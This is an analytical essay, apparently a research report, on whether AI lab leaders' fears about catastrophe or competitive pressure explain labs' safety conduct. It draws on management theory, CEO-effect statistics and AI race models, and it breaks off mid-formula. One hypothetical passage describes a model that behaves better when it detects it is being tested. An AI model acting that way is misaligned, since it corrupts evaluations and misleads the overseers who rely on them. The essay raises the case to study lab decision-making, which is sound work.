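# Do AI leaders' beliefs or competition explain how AI labs behave on safety?

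## What is being explained, and what AI leaders say they believe

A handful of companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several of their leaders have said publicly that such systems could end in catastrophe for humanity, yet they are building them as fast as anyone. Observers disagree about whether this belief affects how the companies behave. Some think a leader who fears for humanity's future will run a more careful company. Others think competition, investors and law push every company towards much the same conduct, whatever its leader believes.

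The best-known record of the fear is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Other signatories included Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI, and several professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023)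 noted that no leaders from Meta had signed, and IT Brew (2023) singled out the absence of Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research.

Signing the sentence committed leaders to little. It gives no probability or date and requires no particular action, so someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred and someone who puts it at one in two could both sign. The Center kept it short to make the worry easier to voice. Signing is therefore only a coarse measure of what leaders believe, and it doesn't show how any of them would act.

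### The labs and their conduct

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. That level rises as models improve, so a law that covers frontier labs has to define them with numbers. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the elementary calculations of a training run) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

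*Safety conduct* is what a lab does about the risks of its models, as opposed to what it says about them. It includes spending, testing, the timing of releases, disclosure and lobbying. Two kinds of document are hard to classify as either words or conduct. A *safety framework* is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A *system card* accompanies a particular model and reports the tests and safeguards for it. A lab could in principle publish both while changing very little in its daily work.

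Some labs also release their models' trained parameters, called *open weights*, which anyone can then download, inspect and modify, as CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* explains. A lab cannot recall weights that others have already copied, so releasing them is a safety decision as well as a business one.

### From fear to indifference

Some AI leaders fear catastrophe, some doubt that the danger is serious or near, and others are indifferent to whether humans or AI systems inherit the world. A few people in the field would even welcome AI successors.

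Amodei is among the more fearful AI leaders. In a January 2026 essay he criticized "doomerism" for using language that reminded him of religion or science fiction, but also wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. When CNN asked Amodei whether he shared that view, he answered, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He would not give a probability, but said the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right path and, on the wrong path, could be higher than the figures in circulation.

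Altman wrote in a 2015 essay that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (reprinted in TimesLIVE, *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears*, 2026). He went on to build one of the fastest-moving companies in the industry. In September 2026 he said that AI progress "should be slower" and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). On 23 September he and Amodei told world leaders that the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, 2026).

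Hassabis and Musk, the other two well-known worriers, said less that month. Hassabis said Amodei's essay on slowing the frontier "points towards the right path forwards", though details still had to be settled. Musk posted "Dario is right". These endorsements of Amodei's proposal reveal little about what either man fears, or how much, although Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement and Musk had backed a call that year for a six-month halt to AI development. TimesLIVE also reports that Google announced in August 2026 that Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Anyone who explains DeepMind's conduct by the beliefs of its head will now need to specify which head they mean.

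Mark Zuckerberg of Meta instead called concentration of power the biggest risk from AI in an essay of 10 August 2026, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. In September he rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each lab already has enough reason to be careful, because customers do not want agents that disregard their instructions and companies are liable for harm (Mathur 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He accepts that AI carries risks but denies that rivals must agree on a pace to manage them. Flat denial comes from outside the labs, from Jensen Huang, head of their chip supplier Nvidia, who put the chance that the world will end in 2030 at zero.

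Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), is harder to classify. In November 2026 he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that develops them, as a critical path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He added that it creates new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). But according to a Korean analysis, OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* ("Self-evolving AI: threat to humanity or public good?"), Tang has also said that the safety under discussion may remain a low-level problem as long as models fall short of real AGI.

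Other people in Chinese AI sound similar. In Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), engineers at the leading Chinese labs say that they trail the American labs by months or more and that an existential threat looks distant from that position. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese developers are advanced enough to see the risks that Americans describe. The blogger jacquesthibs, who surveyed the statements of Chinese lab leaders, reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) the impression that they are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect human-level AI but have not taken seriously the artificial superintelligence that might follow. One exception is Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek. He put his name to a paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy", as The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026)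 notes.

None of the statements above welcomes human replacement or expresses indifference to it. But the idea that replacement would be acceptable is common enough that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, rejected it in November 2026. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote in a post that Common Dreams quotes in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang also warned that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI. His language is much closer to Amodei's than to that of Meta's own chief executive, which suggests that leaders of the same lab can hold different beliefs.

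The Chinese statements raise the possibility that engineers worry less because their models are weaker. If so, a lab's place in the race affects what its people believe, and their beliefs are partly a product of competition. A match between a leader's fears and a lab's caution would then not show that the fears caused the caution.

### The claim and its rival

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ..." and on the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and tests. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will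 hold it back when something looks wrong.

A lab's choices may change the risk even if its leader's values don't affect those choices. The claim under test is that what a leader wants for humanity's future shapes how much care the lab takes. If this is true, replacing a worried chief executive with an unworried one, with the same investors and rivals, would make the lab measurably less careful.

The rival claim is that any leader in the same position would act much the same. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies came close to saying so in 2026, in a petition for an international mechanism to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, think no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better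 by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both hold back. Under the rival claim, a leader who fears AI and one who is optimistic about it could both be sincere and would still release similar models after similar tests at about the same time.

Coxon can compare OpenAI and Anthropic because in three years he worked at both on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic people understand the stakes "but they are locked in a race to get there first". He thought that neither company was acting responsibly. Taken at face value, these remarks, collected in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, favour competition as the explanation, because both labs race even though their beliefs differ.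 But they are one man's impressions, and Amodei pointed out on CNN that Coxon had also praised Anthropic as the most responsible actor in the industry. The labs' conduct may therefore differ too, even though Coxon found neither's acceptable.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory complicates any such comparison. He thinks a leading lab's safety practices spread because rivals copy them to compete for staff, customers and good press. If he is right, the labs would become more alike even though one leader's values started the change, and an observer who saw only the similarity would wrongly conclude that leaders do not matter.

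### Stated and held belief

Testing either claim requires some idea of what leaders believe. Their public statements are weak evidence of this, because even a sincere warning can serve the interests of the leader who makes it.

First, a reputation for caution can help a lab recruit. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for, and that he asks them to tell the firms they turned down. He offers this as proof that good practice spreads. He is also admitting, as the person best placed to know, that such a reputation helps a company compete for scarce engineers.

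The second suspicion is that AI leaders talk about danger to attract capital. On the day of the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether it was a marketing ploy. Warning that a product could overturn civilisation does make it sound powerful. The suspicion returned in 2026, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and, according to The Korea Times, told investors of "existential" dangers in its prospectus. But American securities law requires companies to disclose their material risks, and omissions invite lawsuits, so the passage shows what Anthropic and its lawyers thought prudent to disclose, not necessarily what its chief executive worries about.

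The most serious suspicion is that the rules AI leaders ask for would protect those already ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the regulation Amodei wants would crush new companies with burdens that only rich incumbents can bear. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, similarly called the American leaders' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The charge about new companies fits badly with Anthropic's June proposal, whose thresholds for revenue and research spending would exempt nearly all of them. Even with that exemption, as OhmyNews observes, high safety standards set by leading companies make catching up more expensive, and slowing everyone down tends to keep those companies ahead.

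If self-interest is a reason to discount leaders' warnings about AI, it is also a reason to discount reassurances from leaders who are not afraid. Huang sells the chips that the labs use to train their models. Zuckerberg would have to slow down under the agreement he calls unnecessary. Z.ai was raising $5 billion at almost the same time as American leaders were calling for restraint and Tang was making light of safety debates before AGI.

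Public statements may also understate private fear. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon insisted that the alarm "is not a marketing stunt" and said that executives and senior researchers voice fear in private but soften their wording for the press. This is hearsay about unnamed people, but Coxon had just left the company and had no obvious reason to flatter his former employers. His account also fits how people who talk to journalists as part of their job ordinarily behave.

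Older statements deserve somewhat more weight. Altman wrote his line about the greatest threat to humanity the year he co-founded OpenAI, long before it had anything to sell, and Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so it is hard to read either as advertising. But these are evidence of what the two men believed then, and running a company or seeing new evidence over the following decade could have changed their minds.

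### Three outcomes to compare

Conduct is better evidence of belief than speech when it loses a lab money or position, because profit alone can't easily explain it. A difference in conduct of this kind is a *costly difference*. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes an example he gave on 30 November 2026: the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the work of making a model do what people intend). But Zuckerberg says that Meta delayed its Muse model by several months for safety and security, without asking any rival to wait, because it was "the right thing for people and for us". The two leaders have very different views of the danger but report similar sacrifices,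 and each is the main source for his own claim.

Comparing labs requires measures that outsiders can at least partly check. One is *safety spending*, the share of a lab's money, staff and computing power that goes into finding and reducing risks. It is the most direct measure of a lab's priorities but probably the hardest to observe, since ordinary product work can pass for safety work in a budget. Another is *release timing*, which covers whether a lab holds back a finished model or postpones the next one, and for how long. This is easier to observe because release dates are usually public, but the reasons for a delay are not, and a company whose model is late has a strong incentive to say it was being cautious.

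*Lobbying* covers the bills a lab supports, opposes or pays to influence, and it tests leaders' sincerity in a way that the other two cannot. A leader who says competition stops him from slowing down alone has a real excuse for his spending and release dates, but not for fighting a law that would slow his rivals by the same amount. Supporting such a law is weaker evidence of sincerity, because a leader who wants to protect his lab's lead might support it too.

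## Two theories of why firms act as they do

Management researchers have argued for half a century about whether the people who run a company determine what it does. Two theories from that debate correspond to the two claims about AI labs, though neither was developed with AI in mind. Upper echelons theory attributes a company's choices to the experience, values and personality of its top executives. Institutional theory attributes them to the company's surroundings, especially pressures that make organisations in the same field become more alike.

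### How a leader's values reach a decision

In *Upper Echelons* (1984), Hambrick and Mason argued that top managers' backgrounds partly predict a company's strategy and performance. Hambrick restated the mechanism in a 2007 update, *Upper echelons theory*: executives' experiences, values and personalities affect how they interpret situations, and their interpretations affect their choices.

According to the theory, a strategic decision involves more information than anyone can process, much of it ambiguous, so executives rely on experience and mental shortcuts. *Upper Echelons Theory* (Bekos and Chari, 2026) describes this process in three steps. Executives have a limited *field of vision*, so they watch only part of what is going on. Through *selective perception*, they take in only some of what is in view. They then decide what it means, a step called *interpretation*. They base their choice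 on the resulting picture, which may differ a good deal from the actual situation.

Two AI labs can act differently on safety even if neither chief executive chooses profit over safety. Suppose each lab's safety team finds that a nearly finished model behaves better when it detects a test. One chief executive might read the team's reports every week, while the other sees only a summary of launch readiness and never learns of the finding. If both see it, one may dwell on it while the other skips to the coding scores. If both study it, one may see a warning and the other a quirk that the next training run can fix.

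Executives bring both beliefs and values to these steps. Their beliefs include what they expect to happen and where they think each option would lead, and their values determine how they rank the outcomes. For example, a leader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is a belief, while caring whether humans or AI systems inherit the world is a value. Two leaders with the same values could run very different labs because they disagree about the odds of catastrophe, and an observer could easily mistake this for a difference in how much they care.

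Chief executives rarely take psychological tests for researchers, so most studies use age, education and career history as stand-ins for what executives think. These measures are crude and don't show how an executive's background leads to a decision. Hambrick and Mason also expected the whole top team to predict a company's choices better than its chief executive alone. That matters at a lab such as Meta, where Wang and Zuckerberg describe the danger very differently.

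### When leaders have room to choose

An executive's values can affect a company's conduct only if the executive has the freedom to act on them. Researchers call this freedom *managerial discretion*. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) lists limits on it, including the assets a company already owns, an entrenched culture, pressure to look normal, and a predecessor who stays on as chairman. The last of these could apply to whoever succeeds Hassabis at DeepMind.

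Managers' discretion varies by country and industry. According to Bekos and Chari, the characteristics of top managers predict strategic change better in the computer industry than in natural gas, and those of chief executives predict performance better in the United States than in Japan. Leaders of AI labs seem to have a lot of discretion, since their industry is growing fast and there is no settled way to run such a company. But competition reduces that discretion if a lab that pauses loses customers, staff and funding.

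But competition may also make a leader's temperament matter more. Bekos and Chari report that executives under heavy pressure have less time to analyse a problem and lean more on habit and disposition. A race could leave a chief executive with fewer options while making the choice among them depend more on temperament.

### Why organisations in one field grow alike

DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* why organisations are so similar. They noticed that once a field has formed, people who try sensibly to change their own organisations end up making them more alike. They called this process *institutional isomorphism* and described three forms of it.

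*Coercive* isomorphism results from pressure by the state and other organisations a firm depends on. If a law made every large AI developer publish its safety tests, the developers would produce similar documents even if their leaders held very different beliefs.

*Mimetic* isomorphism occurs when organizations copy others because they are unsure what to do. For example, a lab that doesn't know how to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon may adopt a rival's test.

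*Normative* isomorphism comes from the shared standards of a profession. A researcher who moves from one lab to another, as Coxon did, brings ideas about what a careful lab does.

These pressures differ somewhat from competition. DiMaggio and Powell thought that the state and the professions had replaced the marketplace as the main force making organizations alike. In race models, a lab cuts safety work because rivals would otherwise overtake it. Under isomorphism, a lab copies its peers because it must, because it doesn't know what else to do, or because its staff expect it to, and it may well copy a safety practice. The claim that any leader in the same position would act the same way therefore combines two forces that can push a lab in opposite directions.

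Organisations that look alike on paper can also differ in practice. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly to match society's idea of a proper organisation. This brings them legitimacy and resources, but the structures can get in the way of the work. Organisations deal with this by *decoupling*, which means keeping the formal structure while letting daily practice diverge from it. An AI lab would be decoupling if it published a safety framework but kept setting release dates by its rivals' launches.

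The spread of a practice is weak evidence that labs have become alike. According to *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, many researchers reversed cause and effect by using similarity to explain why practices spread, when similarity is only a possible result. When several labs publish safety frameworks, the useful comparison is how each lab acts when its framework becomes inconvenient.

### Measuring how much chief executives matter

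Researchers have tried to put a number on the influence of chief executives with a family of methods called *variance partitioning*. They collect many years of results from many firms and treat each year's result as a sum:

result = overall average + year + industry + firm + CEO + unexplained remainder

The year term captures the state of the economy, and the industry and firm terms capture lasting advantages or weaknesses. In the most common version, analysts add the terms in that order and record how much each one increases R², the share of the variation in results that the sum accounts for. The *CEO effect* is the last increase:

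CEO effect = R² with year, industry, firm and CEO − R² with year, industry and firm

The CEO effect is large when many chief executives do consistently better or worse than their circumstances predict. It does not show which of their qualities made the difference or whether that difference was for the better.

In a 2007 study of 108 American firms, Crossland and Hambrick attributed 4 percent of the variation in return on assets (profit divided by assets) to the year, 12 percent to industry, 19 percent to the firm and 13 percent to the CEO, and left the remaining 52 percent unexplained. Hambrick and Quigley report that most American studies of profitability find a CEO effect of between 10 and 20 percent.

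*Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) uses 18,467 firm-years (one firm observed for one year) from 1,015 American firms between 1950 and 2009. The share of the variation in return on sales attributed to CEOs rose from 4.1 percent in the first twenty years to 10.9 percent in the next twenty and 16.2 percent in the last twenty, while the industry share fell from 38.7 to 3.7 percent. Quigley and Hambrick suggest that CEOs came to matter more because shareholders had begun to demand bolder moves, competition had sped up and companies had more strategies to choose from. If they are right about competition, it can increase leaders' influence on firms.

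### How much of the effect is luck?

Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, objected that the method attributes the results of luck to chief executives. Even if dice decided each year's profit, some chief executives would have a good five years and others a bad five. A model with a separate term for each chief executive would count those differences as effects of the chief executives.

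Fitza tested this by replacing firms' real returns with random numbers that had the same average and spread. He kept the real firms, industries and tenures and repeated the exercise 100 times. Chief executives had no influence on the random numbers, yet the method produced an average CEO effect of 13.3 percent, compared with 17.7 percent in the real data. According to a summary in Carrier Management (2015), chance could account for over 70 percent of the effect in earlier studies.

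Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the simulation and got similar numbers. They argued that Fitza had used the wrong measure, because ordinary R² never falls when a model gains a term, even a useless one. *Adjusted* R² subtracts the improvement that extra terms would bring by chance. On that measure, the CEO effect was 13.0 percent in the real data and zero in the random data. They also tried multilevel modelling, which treats years as grouped within CEOs, CEOs within firms and firms within industries. With that method, the CEO effect was 21.8 percent in the real data and 0.1 percent in the random data.

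The reply deals well with luck that changes from year to year. But a product that happens to catch on may lift profits for a CEO's whole tenure, and neither correction would remove that kind of luck. In a rejoinder, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) maintained that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use. The size of the effect on profit remains in dispute.

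Profit is also a poor guide to safety conduct, because a chief executive can decide to delay a model or pay for more testing but cannot simply decide that the company will be profitable. Studies of companies' deliberate choices are therefore more relevant to the question about AI labs.

### Chief executives and social responsibility

In *How Much Influence Do CEOs Have on Company Actions and Outcomes?*, Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) studied corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary policies that benefit people other than a company's owners. Their main data were ratings of 819 American firms under 1,199 CEOs from 1993 to 2015. CEOs accounted for 29.8 percent of the variation in these ratings, and 30.3 percent in a smaller set from another provider.

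The figure depends heavily on what each chief executive is compared with. Wernicke and colleagues mainly used *CEO in Context*, which compares a chief executive with the firm's condition just before he or she arrived. In their example, a firm has three successive leaders who score 5, 10 and 12. The second leader's effect is 1 point under older methods, which compare her with the firm's average of 9, but 5 points under CEO in Context, which compares her with her predecessor. Other methods gave lower shares on the same ratings, though the sample sizes differed.

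| Method | What it compares | CEO share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| CEO in Context | A CEO with the firm's record in the two years before the appointment | 29.8% |
| Multilevel modelling | CEOs within firms, and firms within industries, all at once | 22.3% |
| Expanded mover method | CEOs who changed firms, and the other CEOs of those firms | 15.3% |
| Sequential analysis of variance | A CEO with the firm's average over the whole period | 12.7% |
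| Mover method | The same CEO at two or more firms | 6.8% |

The lowest figure comes from only 48 chief executives, who may not be typical, and it includes only the habits that a person carries from one company to the next. The highest includes all lasting changes since the predecessor, even those someone else started. Chief executives probably account for between a fifteenth and a third of the differences in these ratings. Even with CEO in Context, the condition of the firm that a CEO inherited explained more (33.8 percent) than the CEO did.

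As expected, the CEO effect was larger in industries that give executives a lot of discretion (32.7 percent) than in those that give them little (27.0 percent). It was smaller for harmful conduct than for good works. For the concerns that raters recorded about a company, the CEO effect was 21.2 percent, and industry explained another 13.5 percent. AI safety is mostly about preventing harm, so the 21.2 percent figure may be the better guide to it.

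These shares cover everything that distinguishes one chief executive from another, including skill. In *CEO Values and Corporate ESG Performance*, Li, Tosun and Eshraghi tried to isolate values. They built an index of S&P 500 chief executives' values from observable behaviour and personal characteristics, and compared it over a decade with their companies' scores for environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. An index score one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between a chief executive and the average, was associated with an ESG score about 2 percent higher. Companies whose chief executives scored high on the index also did less *greenwashing* (claiming to be greener than they are), which suggests that a leader's values can limit decoupling.

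Two percent is a modest difference, and Li, Tosun and Eshraghi also report that companies achieved it without any loss of firm value. This makes the result less useful for AI, where the hard question is what leaders do when caution loses them money or position.

### Founders and the market for leaders

These statistical methods can't isolate the leader's effect at some AI labs. Quigley and Graffin dropped every firm that had only one chief executive throughout the period, because nobody can then separate the leader's effect from the firm's. Amodei has run Anthropic, and Zuckerberg Meta, since each company began, so the method would exclude both.

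At such companies, the founder may have partly shaped the firm itself. Founders *imprint* a company when their early choices continue to shape it after circumstances or leaders have changed. The Cadburys, a Quaker family, carried their religious values into their chocolate company, which spent on its workers' health and education as it grew. Founders can imprint a company through hiring. If, as Amodei says, many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its safety practices, a less careful successor would have to win them over or replace them. Founders can also imprint a company through its charter, the legal document that states its purpose and can determine who appoints its directors. Later leaders inherit both the staff and the charter, so a founder's values can become an institutional pressure on them.

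Imprinting complicates the thought experiment of replacing a worried chief executive with an unworried one. If the lab stayed careful, it might be because leaders don't matter, or because the previous leader's influence was strong enough for the lab's habits to outlast the change.

The market also influences which beliefs lab leaders hold, because investors, boards and employees help select those leaders. A person convinced that nobody should build advanced AI is unlikely to found a frontier lab and would struggle to raise billions of dollars for one. Someone who fears the technology but thinks careful people should build it first can found a lab and raise the money. A leader's beliefs might then affect what the lab does, even though replacing that leader would change little because the same selection process would produce a similar successor.

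Research on ordinary companies faces this problem too. In *Is ESG a Managerial Style?*, Zein, Cai and colleagues found that CEOs who had worked for nonprofit organisations tended to lead companies with better ESG performance. But a board that already wanted better ESG performance could have hired a CEO for that background. Wernicke and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by looking only at 359 changes of leader that followed a death, illness or ordinary retirement, which a board is unlikely to have timed to suit a new policy. The CEO effect was still 26.9 percent. That makes it less likely that boards were changing leader and policy together, although they still chose the successors.

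### Three tests for the cases

There are too few frontier labs, and too few changes of leader among them, for variance partitioning to work. The evidence has to come from individual cases instead, and three tests can help interpret them.

Both theories can explain why a lab publishes a safety framework when doing so takes little effort and wins approval. Their explanations differ when following the framework requires a sacrifice, because imitation cannot easily explain why a lab would keep to it while its rivals don't. A delay that the lab would have needed anyway does not count as a sacrifice.

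One test is whether a lab's conduct changes when its market changes but its leader stays. If the lab drops a safety commitment once rivals catch up, competition is the likely explanation. If the commitment survives, the leader's values or the founder's lasting influence probably played a part. This test is imperfect because leaders change their minds. A leader who comes to think the danger is smaller may sincerely loosen a policy, though a change of mind is more suspect if it came after the commercial pressure than before it.

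**Do different leaders under the same pressure act differently?** If several labs respond differently to the same demand at the same time, this suggests that their leaders had a choice and chose differently. The pressure has to be comparable, because a lab with rich owners and many customers can refuse demands that a lab short of cash cannot. If the labs all respond the same way, the pressure may have left them no choice, or they may have copied one leader, as in Amodei's "race to the top".

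## What race models say a cautious leader can change

Management researchers disagree about how much freedom a leader has, but economists who model AI development mostly assume complete freedom and ask whether a leader who fears catastrophe would act on that fear. They use *race models*, which are games in which firms competing for a prize trade safety against speed. In some of these models, a cautious leader's fears change nothing, even though nobody overrules him. In others, he has some influence, depending on the assumptions about the danger and his rivals.

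In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, several teams compete to build the first AI, and each decides how much care to take. More care makes a catastrophe less likely, but it also makes the team less likely to finish first. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn points out that the other teams stop once one succeeds, so a team's care makes the outcome safer only if that team wins.

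### The boldest lab sets the level

Polborn's own model gives a careful lab even less influence. Every lab ends up with an AI to compete with, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys them all. Each lab *i* chooses a level x_i, which measures how much it lets its AI do independently. A higher level makes the AI both more powerful and more dangerous. Somewhere there is a threshold that triggers a catastrophe, but nobody knows where. Lab *i*'s expected payoff is:

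U_i = [1 − F(x_max)] · (x_i^α / Σ x_j^α) · π_i − F(x_max)

Here x_max is the highest level that any lab chooses, and F(x_max) is the probability that it triggers a catastrophe. The fraction is lab *i*'s chance of winning if everyone survives. It equals the lab's level raised to the power α, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all labs. The exponent α measures how much a stronger AI helps a lab win. Every lab has about the same chance whatever it does when α is near zero, while the lab with the strongest AI almost certainly wins when α is very large.

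The model represents a leader's values with π_i, the value of winning to lab *i* on a scale where surviving without winning is 0 and catastrophe is −1. A leader with π_i = 1 would be indifferent between surviving without winning and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that bet. A leader with π_i = 0.1 would accept a gamble between victory and catastrophe only if the chance of catastrophe were below about one in eleven.

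Suppose one lab is stricter about safety than another. The danger depends only on the loosest lab, so the stricter lab can relax a little and raise its chance of winning without making a catastrophe more likely. This remains true until it is as loose as the loosest lab. In any *equilibrium* (a set of choices where no lab could do better by changing only its own), all labs therefore choose the same level of safety.

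A lab that goes beyond the shared level does raise the danger, for itself as well as for everyone else. The lab with the highest π is the first to find that extra risk worth taking, so the shared level can last only if that lab is content with it. The values of all the other labs drop out. With N labs, and π_N for the boldest lab's value, a level x below the maximum can be an equilibrium only if:

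α · (N − 1)/N² · π_N / (1 + π_N/N) ≤ x · F′(x) / [1 − F(x)]

The left side reflects what the boldest lab gains by loosening its limits. The right side is the *survival elasticity*, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by one percent. There is also always an equilibrium in which every lab is completely reckless, because restraint protects nobody when a rival has dropped all its limits. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, which he treats as the one labs would naturally settle on.

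### A worked example

These illustrative numbers are not from Polborn's paper. Two labs compete, with α = 6. There is no danger up to x = 0.2, and above that F(x) = 1 − e^−(x−0.2). With this F, the survival elasticity equals x, and the left side of the condition becomes 1.5π / (1 + π/2), where π is the bolder lab's value.

If the bolder lab values the prize at 1, the left side equals 1, the safest equilibrium is x = 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^−0.8, or 55 percent. The result is the same whether the cautious lab values the prize at 0.9 or 0.1, because its value isn't part of the calculation. If the bolder lab's value falls to 0.5 and the other lab's is no higher, the safest equilibrium drops to x = 0.6 and the chance of catastrophe to 33 percent.

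If the cautious leader cuts his own level from 1 to 0.9 while his rival stays at 1, his chance of winning falls from 50 to 35 percent, but the chance of catastrophe remains 55 percent. With no rival, either lab would choose 0.2 and run no risk, since it would win anyway.

In this model, replacing a worried chief executive with an unworried one changes nothing unless the newcomer is bolder than every rival, in which case all the labs loosen their limits.

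A leader who doubts the danger has a similar effect to one who badly wants to win. Suppose the bolder lab's leader still values the prize at 1 but thinks the danger builds up half as fast as it really does. The safest equilibrium moves to x = 2, and the true chance of catastrophe rises from 55 to 83 percent. The other lab follows, even if its leader has estimated the danger correctly.

The race model predicts that all labs choose the same level of caution, but Polborn adds an exception. If being less cautious costs money, for example because it takes investment in more powerful models, a lab that values the prize considerably less may stay more cautious than the others. A visible difference in caution between two labs would therefore be compatible with the race model. It would not necessarily make anyone safer, because the danger still depends on the least cautious lab.

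The decisiveness of an advantage can matter more than anyone's values. Polborn also considers a simpler case in which danger rises linearly. If two labs value the prize at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, his formula gives a 7 percent chance of catastrophe when α, which measures how decisive an advantage is, equals 3, and a 42 percent chance when it equals 30.

### Does the number of labs matter?

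Polborn finds that the chance of catastrophe is highest with two competitors, provided that the boldest values the prize at no more than 1. When a lab has more rivals, loosening its safety standards slightly is less likely to change who wins, but causing a catastrophe would be just as bad for it. In the worked example, if the boldest lab values the prize at 0.5, the chance of catastrophe falls from 33 percent with two labs to 31 percent with three and 21 percent with five.

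A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached the opposite conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). They find that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources from safety towards speed and so raises the risk. The two models disagree because their assumptions differ. In the earlier one, restraint uses no resources, though it makes the AI weaker, and a lab that pushes its AI further than its rivals do faces all the extra danger, however many rivals it has. In the later one, firms must divide limited resources between safety and speed. That seems closer to how labs work, because safety research competes with capability research for chips and engineers.

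The later model also helps explain why leaders who warn about AI keep building it. In the model, firms above a critical market size race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. If she is right, racing doesn't show that a leader's warnings are insincere, since he may simply expect others to race without him.

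### What one lab's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the difference between restraint by one lab and a *common rule*, a limit that binds every competitor. He models three labs during a takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

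Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive. It also means spending more months with the models that already exist, so delay reduces the total danger only if the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. Gan then asks how much danger another month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. He calls this amount the *hurdle*:

hurdle under a common rule = r

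hurdle for a racing lab = N·r + κ(N − 1)π

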